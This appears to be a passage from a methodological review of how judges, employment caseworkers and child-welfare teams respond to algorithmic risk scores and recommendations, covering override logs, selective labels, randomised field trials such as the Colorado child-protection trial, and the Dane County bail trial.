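Bail decisions have a clearer standard. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where the law requires judges to release most defendants while limiting *misconduct*, which means missed court dates and new arrests before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention. Judges may override it for any reason. Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

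A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second reason concerns accuracy. To isolate it, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. If misconduct was higher among the people she released, she chose worse than the algorithm would have.

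Judges detained some of that lowest-scoring 80%, so the researchers could not observe what those people would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. To address it, they relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of people.

In an invented example, judges who release 85% of the defendants below some cutoff on the risk score see misconduct from 13% of those released, while judges who release 95% see it from 15%. Extending the line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang repeated the calculation for many cutoffs to cover the judges' different release rates.

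The estimate assumes that the line continues as expected beyond the most lenient judges. Many judges released nearly everyone below most cutoffs, so the line doesn't have to extend far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without the random rota, estimates of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would have ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the best or the worst was assumed about every detained defendant.

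Using the rota, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random, so they were similar to the caseworkers in the West office, or worse. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm show that at least some people could improve on its recommendations.

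Nobody could have told the better judges from the worse ones using an override log. Both groups overrode at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

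An agency shouldn't use this method to rank its staff. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to identify which judges were good, and the researchers report only the share who were.

The result concerns T − A, so the judges may still have been better with the algorithm than on their own (T − H). The result also does not hold for every court. In the Wisconsin bail study, the scoring system alone was not clearly better than the judge.

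Override rates can change even when outcomes hardly do. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a later paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An agency that looked only at override records would have seen compliance rise and then fall sharply.

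### Private information or a different goal

Bail judges have one lawful aim, limiting misconduct, so a judge whose overrides increase it is doing badly. Most caseworkers have several aims, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may have been meant to serve another aim. Rambjer examined this possibility in a working paper covering 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service in 2022.

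The service's algorithm estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search alone and that the rest join a programme, such as job-search coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the estimate behind it. They overrode it in 13.5% of cases. They put 9% of the people recommended to search alone into programmes, and let 54% of those recommended for a programme search alone.

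The booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random, so Rambjer could use the method from the bail study. Rambjer judged selections by how many of the people left to search alone found full-time work within six months. When the caseworkers and the algorithm were compared at equal shares of jobseekers left to search alone, the caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower. The raw rates were almost the same, at 56.5% for the caseworkers and an estimated 56.6% if they had always followed the algorithm. But the caseworkers left 87% of jobseekers to search alone, while the algorithm would have left 91%, and a more selective choice should produce a higher rate. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm, though 71% beat random assignment.

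By the agency's own figures, the algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for guessing. The agency had also added cutoffs that changed with the length of unemployment, which made the algorithm's ranking worse. Only 5% of caseworkers beat the raw score without those cutoffs.

The caseworkers may have been bad at predicting, or they may have been trying to do something else. They had to give a reason when they departed from a recommendation for coaching, so we can look at what happened to people by the reason given. The last column compares their employment rate with the 55.6% that Rambjer estimates for jobseekers in general.

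| Reason for letting the person search alone | Jobseekers | Difference in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work, in the caseworker's view | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

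The top row is the clearest case of private information, because the jobseeker tells the caseworker about a job that starts next month and the algorithm cannot know about it. In the overrides for company directors, caseworkers were applying the agency's guidelines, which treat directors as ineligible for the programme. An evaluator who scored overrides by employment would count these as mistakes, because the directors did badly on their own. Jobseekers who declined fall between these two cases, since caseworkers were supposed to consider their wishes but could have insisted.

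Rambjer takes the 6.8 points in the second row as a sign that caseworkers can predict reasonably well, and that much of the shortfall therefore comes from pursuing other goals. This inference is the weakest step in the argument. Another table in the same paper covers only 69 overrides made for this reason and splits them by how well the caseworker did overall. The two groups' employment rates are 35% and 56%, neither clearly above the 55.6% benchmark. As Rambjer points out, people recommended for coaching also differ from jobseekers in general.

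Caseworkers could reasonably send people to the programmes that would help them most, even if others are more likely to stay unemployed. Someone with fair job prospects might gain more from a welding course than someone with poor ones. If caseworkers were doing this well, their overrides should have raised total employment. Instead, the share of jobseekers in full-time work after six months was about 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker who overrode the algorithm at the average rate than for one who never did. After twelve months, with less data, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, though some training may take longer than that to pay off. On the evidence so far, caseworkers probably had aims that weren't built into the algorithm, but nothing suggests that they were good at achieving them.

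### What caseworkers say about the scores

A log can't show whether anyone thought about a recommendation before making the decision that matched it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible child maltreatment and decided which to investigate. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be placed in care within two years. These teams were told to discuss the report and reach a view before looking at the score.

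When the score matched the caseworkers' view, they said so and moved on, and the researchers found no instance of anyone questioning it. Caseworkers had no use for scores in the middle of the scale. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the share of children placed in care at each score, from which they could have learned what a 12 meant, but they discussed only the score.

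When the score contradicted the caseworkers, they discussed it at length, mostly to explain why they thought it was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to a single factor, such as a parent's drinking, or that it left out what they knew about the family. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19, arguing that the score was too high because it couldn't account for the details of the parenting.

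Some of these objections were correct. The tool didn't use anything in the current report, so its score couldn't reflect a new injury. Other objections were mistaken, such as when caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, though the model had no criminal-justice data. Few caseworkers knew much about how the scores worked, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

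Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team took ambiguous evidence of an injury more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team that had been ready to close a report of sexual abuse contacted the colleagues already dealing with the family after seeing a score of 20. On another occasion, a team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision because of the score, a concern that could lead a team to consider a score it didn't believe.

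An ordinary log of these meetings would be misleading because it would count every match between score and decision as a recommendation followed, when the team had usually decided before looking at the score. Recording the team's first view would have shown how little the scores changed its decisions.

The researchers also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions across the referrals, and took this as confirmation that the scores had little influence. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence of that, because its margin of error includes the possibility that the odds of an investigation were about three times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The meetings also took place in one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts are better evidence of how people argue with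 a score than of how often they defer to one.

### When overriding takes more effort than accepting

In many services, caseworkers can accept a recommendation with no further work but have to justify an override. Rambjer, drawing on internal documents and staff interviews, reports that caseworkers at the Swedish employment service who departed from a recommendation for coaching, but not those who accepted it, had to choose a reason from a list or write their own. They wrote their own in 86% of the 3,161 recorded departures. Moving someone into coaching against the algorithm's advice took even more effort, because a committee had to approve it. In Allegheny County, a supervisor had to approve overrides.

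An agency may have good reasons for such rules. Perhaps a call worker should have to persuade someone else before deciding not to investigate a high-risk child's case. But the rules also distort the log, which can make a service appear to be improving when it is getting worse.

In the earlier East office example, caseworkers override 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. The agency now requires a written reason for every override. The caseworkers are busy, so they drop the 40 overrides they feel least sure about and accept the recommendation instead. In 25 of those cases, the recommendation was wrong.

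| East office | No reason needed | Written reason needed |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 6% |
| Share of overrides that correct an error | 80% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 96% | 95% |

Under a justification rule, caseworkers override less often and are right more often when they do, yet ten more clients in every thousand get the wrong decision. The log doesn't show this, because the 40 abandoned objections look the same as agreement. In the West office, the same rule would raise accuracy by discouraging bad overrides. So an agency can't tell whether a justification rule is helping unless it finds the right answers for a sample of cases where caseworkers accepted the recommendation.

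In the Swedish data, where the algorithm recommended coaching and the file contained no reason for departing from it, Rambjer generally had to assume that the caseworker had followed the recommendation. A caseworker who disagreed but skipped the form would therefore have counted as compliant. Most overrides came with no explanation because the rule covered only one kind of recommendation. The published rates imply about 17,500 overrides, so fewer than one in five had a recorded reason.

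Besides the paperwork, a caseworker who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong has to answer for it alone, while one who followed it can point to the tool. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with judges feeling safer being lenient when an algorithm had recommended it. Caseworkers in a live service may likewise accept a recommendation as much to avoid blame as because they think it is right.

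Written reasons have their own bias because people write them after making up their minds. The Douglas County teams easily found objections to scores they disliked, including objections to data the model didn't use. A recorded reason shows how the caseworker defended the override, which may not be why they made it. If only overrides need reasons, the agency also doesn't learn why caseworkers accepted wrong recommendations that the power to override was meant to catch.

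The log would be fairer if recording an acceptance took as much effort as recording an override. The agency could require a short reason in a random tenth of all cases, whatever the decision, and give caseworkers a box to tick when they accept a recommendation they disagree with. In the East office, that box could have revealed the 40 abandoned objections, and a reviewer who checked them would have found that 25 were right.

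## Field trials that randomise access to a risk score in child protection

A field trial can show whether recommendations help caseworkers, which override logs can't. The agency picks live cases at random, shows caseworkers the recommendation for those cases but not for the rest, and compares what happens to the clients in the two groups.

Child protection suits such trials because staff must choose which cases get their attention. Grimon and Mills (2025), who report a Colorado trial in *Better Together?*, note that US agencies handle about four million calls about suspected abuse or neglect each year. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. Abuse may continue if they leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation frightens a family and uses time that another child needed.

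Nobody knows the right decision for each of these children, so a trial can't count correct decisions and calculate T or H. It compares average outcomes instead, such as how many children later go to hospital with injuries. Hospitals record these visits whether or not the agency investigated, which avoids the selective-labels problem that complicated the bail studies.

### Randomising cases, caseworkers or offices

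Randomising individual cases gives the most precise estimate for a given number of clients, because each caseworker handles cases with and without the recommendation, and differences between caseworkers largely cancel out. The drawback is *spillover*, an effect of the recommendations on cases in the comparison group. If a caseworker learns from the scores to take a long history of neglect reports more seriously, she will probably do so when the score is hidden too.

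Suppose an office gets 70% of decisions right with no tool and 80% right with one. If 30% of that ten-point effect leaks into the comparison cases, staff will get 73% of them right, and the trial will measure a gain of 80 − 73 = 7 points. In general,

measured effect = true effect × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the effect that leaks. The evaluator also needs about twice as many cases to detect 7 points as to detect 10. Spillover can exaggerate an effect as well. If staff linger over cases with a score and rush the others, accuracy on the comparison cases might drop to 67%, and the trial would report a gain of 13 points.

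Randomising caseworkers means that no one handles some cases with the risk score and others without it, though colleagues still talk to each other. It works only if the agency assigns cases without regard to difficulty, as the Swedish employment service roughly does. It doesn't work where decisions are made jointly by teams whose members change.

Randomising whole offices limits spillover further, but at a high price in precision. Clients of the same office share a manager, a neighbourhood and local habits, so a second hundred cases from that office adds less information than a hundred from elsewhere. The usual correction is

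effective number of cases = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases per office and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between offices. With 20 offices, 200 cases in each and a ρ of only 0.02, the 4,000 cases are worth about 800.

An agency can measure spillover by combining two of these designs. It leaves a few randomly chosen offices without the tool and, in the others, randomises which cases have a visible score. In the example above, staff would get 70% of cases right in the offices without the tool. In the other offices, they would get 73% right without a visible score and 80% right with one. The spillover is the three-point difference between 70% and 73%.

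### What to settle before the trial starts

The tool should calculate and store a score for every comparison case without showing it to anyone. The evaluator can then compare children with the same score across the two groups, and check how well the score predicts harm where it could not have influenced the decision. Staff should go through the same steps for both groups, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake the effect of pausing to open the software for an effect of the score.

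The main analysis should compare all cases for which the score was available, whether or not staff looked at it, with the comparison group. This is called an *intention-to-treat* estimate. Staff may look mainly at the difficult cases, and including only those would bias the result against the tool. Recording separately how often staff looked at the score helps to explain a disappointing result. Liu and colleagues mention a large employment-service pilot in which caseworkers mostly ignored the programme suggestions.

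Evaluators also need to choose their outcomes in advance. If a tool has no effect and an evaluator tests six unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will look significant. A written plan should specify the main outcome, when measurement starts and stops, and how to combine several outcomes into one.

### The Colorado trial

The Colorado trial ran for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022, in one of the state's largest counties. Apart from emergencies, most reports to the hotline there go to a team of about six social workers, who meet the following weekday morning. They read the report, look up the family's history and decide together whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30% of reports.

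For about half the families, one team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool after someone had read the report aloud, and told the others each child's score. The scores ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The screen displayed the household's highest score most prominently. It also showed the chance of placement for each score (14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20), but the teams seem to have discussed only the scores. The algorithm relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, nearly all of which the team could look up anyway, and used nothing from the new report.

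For the other families, the screen showed no score. The team wrote "No Score" in its notes and carried on with its discussion.

Grimon and Mills randomly assigned mothers to the two groups and placed children in their mother's group. A child therefore stayed in the same group if the family was reported again. Repeat reports were common, with the average child appearing in 2.2 reports during the trial. If each report had been randomised separately, a comparison child who was reported twice more would have had a 75% chance that a team with access to the score would review at least one of those reports.

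The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state, so a family that moved to another Colorado county stayed in the data. Their plan listed several kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, including visits for injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, and avoidable trips to the emergency room. They started counting 30 days after the first report because an investigator may send a child for overdue treatment, and that visit would look like harm.

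### How large was the fall in injuries?

The best-known result is a 29% fall in injury admissions, which Grimon and Mills still reported in their abstract as revised in August 2025, based on 3,431 children. In February 2026 they replaced it with a fall of 21%, or 3.4 fewer admissions per 100 children (p = 0.068), estimated from all 4,681 children. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 2%.

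The researchers have reason to think the new figure is too low. Children who entered the trial near its end had little time to go to hospital before the researchers stopped counting, which would make the two groups look more alike.

The researchers' preferred outcome is an index that combines six kinds of visit. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and the others, whose index was 0.46 standard deviations lower. The plan had named the kinds of visit but not how to combine them, and that choice matters when a p-value is this close to 0.05. Other ways of combining them all suggest less harm, but some give weaker evidence. Counting each visit only once gives a p-value of 0.10, and the share of children who went to hospital at all hardly changed.

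The most striking result is that the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, those with the most visits, was about 60% lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.004). But the plan did not include this analysis, and 1% of 4,681 is only about 47 children. The trial is good evidence that the score reduced serious harm in this county, but much weaker evidence for the size of the reduction.

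Software errors also complicated the trial. In the first months, the system overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers had to drop 238 children. The attempted repair then put all the children on a report into the tool group whenever their assignments conflicted, which moved 80 children out of the comparison group. It also assigned children with no recorded mother one by one, so three such siblings would stay in the comparison group only if all three were assigned to it, a chance of one in eight instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings. As a severe test, they also gave every child who had switched groups the lowest possible harm score. The estimated effect shrank only from 0.050 to 0.041, though it was no longer statistically significant. An agency can avoid many of these problems by storing the original assignments in a file that the live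 system can't change.

### Did the effect leak into the comparison group?

The same social workers discussed families with and without scores, often on the same morning, so seeing scores for some families could have affected their decisions about others. Grimon and Mills checked whether comparison children fared differently on days when a larger share of the team's other cases came with a score, and found no sign that they did. However, the margin of error is wide enough that a typical increase in that share could have raised or lowered the harm index by about 0.04, almost as much as the main effect.

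The test can also detect spillover only within a day. Social workers who gradually learned from the scores would have applied that learning to comparison families every day, regardless of how many scores they saw on a given day. The estimated benefit disappeared among the last quarter of children to enter the trial. The researchers suggest that these children had too little follow-up time, which is plausible, but gradual learning would have produced the same pattern. If social workers did apply what they learned to comparison families, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

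### Better outcomes without more agreement

Seeing the scores did not lead the teams to investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. An earlier draft reported that teams with the tool became relatively less likely to investigate high-scoring children and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones, but the current version withdraws this finding. The pattern came from 544 children in the earlier sample whose reports went to an overflow group that never opened the tool. Without those children, teams that could see the scores and teams that could not were almost equally likely to investigate children with the same score.

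Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that showing the score seemed to improve the targeting of visits by predicted risk. Successive analyses of the same trial have reached three different conclusions: that decisions moved towards the score, that they moved away from it, and finally that they did neither. Agencies often want to act on interim results, but these changes are a good reason to wait for the final ones.

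Children could be safer even if the teams did not follow the score, because the score summarises the family's past, while the decision depends largely on what the caller has just described. State law required an investigation of some allegations even if the child's score was low, and ruled out investigating others even if it was high. A team could therefore help more children by choosing better among those with similar scores.

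In a hypothetical example, an agency receives reports about 200 children, half with high risk scores and half with low ones. Forty of the children are in serious danger, and 30 of those have high scores. The agency can investigate 60 children.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring children investigated | 35 (15 in danger) | 30 (22 in danger) |
| Low-scoring children investigated | 25 (5 in danger) | 30 (8 in danger) |
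| Children in danger reached | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Decisions that match the score | 55% | 50% |

Here a decision agrees with the score if the agency investigates a high-scoring child or does not investigate a low-scoring one. Agreement falls by five points, but the agency reaches ten more children in danger. An evaluator who judged the tool by agreement would have concluded that it failed.

Some evidence suggests that the Colorado teams chose better when they had the score. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it had one. Among children whom teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, though this estimate is only borderline significant. The difference was largest among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, whose harm index was almost 0.6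 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it (p = 0.070).

Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new report. The meeting notes modestly support this. Teams mentioned siblings or custody in about 63% of discussions with the score available and 59% without it, and used words such as "new" or "prior" in 69% and 65%. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanation that any score on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

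The proposed mechanism would also require investigations to prevent a lot of harm. Random assignment meant that both groups of children faced about the same danger on average. If the 70% whom teams left alone were 0.06 standard deviations safer with the score, the 30% they investigated must have been in greater danger by about 0.14 (0.06 × 70/30). For harm to fall by 0.05 across all children, the investigations would then have had to prevent all of that extra harm and slightly more. This is possible, and the margins of error are wide enough that the investigations may not have had to prevent so much, but it is another reason to suspect that the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

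The trial could not include a group for which the algorithm decided alone, because state law would not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated a best case for an agency that investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would come to more harm when the algorithm skipped an investigation that the team had carried out. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, social workers with the score still did slightly better than this best case, though the difference could be due to chance. So T probably isn't below A in this county, but the evidence doesn't show that T is above A.

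### Northampton County, and why referrals are a weaker measure

In a newer trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, decisions did move towards the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial gave them a risk score alongside the usual case records. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

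Foster care protects a child who is in danger at home but harms one who isn't, so an increase in placements doesn't by itself show that the tool helped. Judging the tool requires knowing what happened to the children afterwards, and a fall in injuries is easier to interpret than a fall in referrals.

The number of referrals can change without a matching change in children's safety, because a referral depends on someone deciding to report a family. A neighbour may stop calling once she sees that the agency has stepped in, even if the parents still neglect the child. Placing more children in foster care can also reduce referrals, because those children no longer live with the parents people complained about, but this reduction doesn't show that they needed to leave home. Services can increase referrals, because families that receive them meet more professionals who are legally obliged to report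 suspicions.

Allegheny County's tool at first predicted re-referral as well as removal from home. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

In Colorado, the hospital index fell with access to the score, but re-referrals showed no clear change. Comparison children averaged 2.16 re-referrals, and access to the score changed this by −0.10, well within the margin of error of about 0.27, so an evaluator who looked only at re-referrals would have found no effect.

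Hospital records have weaknesses too. Most injuries are accidents, some parents avoid hospitals, and doctors record maltreatment diagnoses too rarely for a trial of this size to use them alone. But injuries are less affected than new referrals by what neighbours and teachers think the agency is already doing.

### Small and fading effects elsewhere

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where the agency's case-management system could display a risk score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. This difference was an accident of the software, not the result of randomisation, so they used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in afternoon decisions after the tool arrived from the change in morning decisions over the same period.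 The method gives the right answer if morning and afternoon decisions would have changed in the same way without the tool.

The data cover 2020 to 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, each for one person on one referral. When the score was available, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive form of assessment. They did not treat higher-risk referrals differently. The effects were small and faded after the early months.

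Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' discretion limited the tool's influence. Spillover could also explain why the measured effect faded. The same people staffed the morning and afternoon meetings, so if they learned from the morning scores to leave certain low-risk families alone, they could have started doing the same in the afternoon. The gap between the meetings would then close even though the tool was still affecting decisions. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether to keep the tool, and a comparison with an office that never had the score would help distinguish them.

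A fourth study, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, randomised each day's teams, so that a team saw scores for either all of its cases that day or none, which prevented scored and unscored cases from mixing in one meeting. However, Grimon and Mills point out that families who were reported again were also randomised again, so families with repeated reports were more likely to have a visible score at some point. The design is therefore better for measuring the effect on one day's decisions than on a child's health over the following year. The trial also had too little statistical power for a null result to be strong evidence that the scores had no effect.

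The Douglas County transcripts, in which high scores changed only two decisions, probably come from this trial. Fitzpatrick worked on both the transcript study and the trial, and in each, some teams saw the scores and others didn't. If so, the transcripts help explain the trial but shouldn't count as a separate test of the tool.

### Four studies, probably in four counties

Anyone adding up this evidence has to count each trial only once. The Colorado trial has produced a halfway report and several versions of the main paper, some under different titles. It took place in neither Douglas County, which Grimon and Mills name as an earlier user of a similar tool, nor Northampton County, which is in another state.

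It is harder to tell whether the unnamed western county is the one in the Colorado trial. Both counties are large and screen referrals in teams, and the studies cover the same years. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the western study, also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial. But the western county held meetings in the morning and the afternoon, with up to four people per team, while the Colorado teams met in the morning and had about six. The western data contain roughly 2,700 records a month, compared with fewer than 900 in Colorado, although the two studies may count people differently. Haim and Vaithianathan also describe the Colorado trial as being in "a similar setting to ours", which would be an odd way to refer to the same county.

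| Study | Cases and place | Who got the score | Decisions | Outcomes for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | 4,681 children, large Colorado county | Random by family | Same share investigated, including at high scores | Harm index down 0.05 SD; injury admissions down 21% (p = 0.068); re-referrals about the same |
| Baron and colleagues | 4,752 referrals, Northampton County | Random | More services and placements at the highest risk | Fewer later referrals |
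| Haim and Vaithianathan | About 130,000 records, large western county | Morning meetings only, not random | Slightly fewer low-risk investigations, fading over time | Main estimates cover decisions only |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Probably Douglas County, Colorado | Random by team and day | Too little power for a firm answer | Poorly suited to long-term outcomes |

The score seems to have changed different decisions in different places. In Northampton it changed decisions about the children at highest risk, in the western county decisions about those at lowest risk, and in Colorado the choice among children with similar scores. One likely reason is that the staff were deciding different things. The Colorado teams decided whether a new report justified a visit, which the law often determined. The Northampton supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a family's history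 may count for more in that decision.

Staff may also have had different habits before they had the score. In the previous year, the Colorado agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another investigation may have added little. A county that had been overlooking such families would have more to gain from following the score.

The results may also conflict less than they appear to. In Colorado, about 3.5% of comparison children went into foster care, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the score runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, so the trial could have missed an increase in placements of nearly half. If placements rose only among the highest-risk children, as in Northampton, the average increase across all children could be smaller than that.

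The measured effect also depends on how long researchers keep measuring. The two larger randomised trials lasted 14 and 17 months, while the tool was new and staff were getting used to it. In the western county, the effect on decisions was near its peak in the first few months, so an evaluation that ended then would have led the agency to expect a larger effect than the score went on to have.

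## Why a recommendation can fail to improve decisions

In child protection, a risk score seems to have made children safer in one county while changing few decisions in another. An agency whose own trial finds no gain has to decide whether to replace the tool, retrain its staff or spend the money elsewhere. The average result is little help with that choice, because advice can fail at several stages before it reaches the client. An evaluator can check them in order:

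1. Was the advice informative? It has to contain something true that the caseworker didn't already know.
2. Did it change what she believed about the case?
3. Did the new belief change what she did?
4. Did her action change what happened to the client?

Suppose 100 jobseekers at an employment office are heading for long-term unemployment, and its caseworkers would overlook all of them. A new tool flags 60 of them. The caseworkers believe the flag in 30 cases but can find training places for only 12 people, and the training gets 4 of those 12 into work sooner. A tool that flagged 80 would probably help nobody else, since the office would still have only 12 places.

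A recommendation can fail to improve decisions because the people making them ignore it or don't know about it. In interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in one US state, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges called a tool that predicted reoffending "useless" and "a waste of time", and routinely ignored it. Others didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it. A trial in those courts would probably find no effect, however good the predictions were.

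*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Two randomised trials, one with a judge in Wisconsin and one with employment caseworkers in Switzerland, measured enough of the stages to suggest why.

### How hiding the recommendation makes the comparison possible

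Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge chose between release and cash bail at each person's first hearing after arrest. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, but the researchers gave it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half of cases.

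Because of selective labels, nobody can see how often the judge required bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how randomisation avoids this problem.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime (correct) | 560 | 582 |
| Released, new crime (wrong) | 140 | 138 |
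| Cash bail (right or wrong, unknown) | 300 | 280 |

Random assignment means that, apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Call that number N. The judge required unnecessary bail from N − 560 people without the recommendation and from N − 582 with it. N is unknown, but it drops out of the subtraction, leaving 22 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. There were also 2 fewer releases followed by a crime, so the recommendation prevented 24 mistakes per 1,000 cases. In general, with each term as a share of all cases in its group,

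T − H = change in correct releases − change in wrong releases

The method requires that the recommendation affect people only through the judge's decision. This would not hold if a judge told a defendant that the computer had rated him high-risk and hearing this changed the defendant's behaviour. The method also requires that earlier cases not affect later ones. The researchers made such effects less likely by using only first arrests.

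The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so a comparison with the tool alone produces a range instead of a single figure. Readers can trace this range to the published counts.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both for release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and tool both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge released, tool recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
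| Judge required bail, tool recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

When the judge and the tool agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements matter for comparing their accuracy. In 195 of the cases in the first column, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, and later records show who was right. If a quarter of those people committed a new crime, the tool was right about 49 of them and the judge about 146, so the tool made 97 more mistakes. In the other 89 disagreements, nobody knows who was right. In total, the tool would have made between 8 and 186 more mistakes than the judge, depending on how many of those 89 cases it got right. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining information from both groups.

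### What happened in Dane County

Showing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, though it was not clearly better or worse at avoiding releases that led to new crimes. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the tool alone made significantly more mistakes overall than the judge when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent crime.

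The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it for a decision in each case. It too would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had only the tool's inputs, while the judge had information from the hearing, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

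Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. The judge disagreed with it in 232 of 948 cases (24.5%) when it was shown and in 284 of 943 (30.1%) when it was not. Only the disagreements in the first group are overrides, so the paper's statement that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases describes hearings where the judge never saw it. The share of people who had to post bail stayed at about 25%, so the advice affected who had to post bail more than how many people did.

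The advice reached the third stage and changed some decisions, but accuracy did not improve. The problem most likely lies in the first stage. If a tool recommends unnecessary bail too often, a judge who moves towards its recommendations will adopt some of its mistakes along with its corrections. The researchers also checked whether the advice was good only for certain defendants. The best rule they found would show the judge the advice only in cases with high scores on all three risks, and would lower the error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing it.

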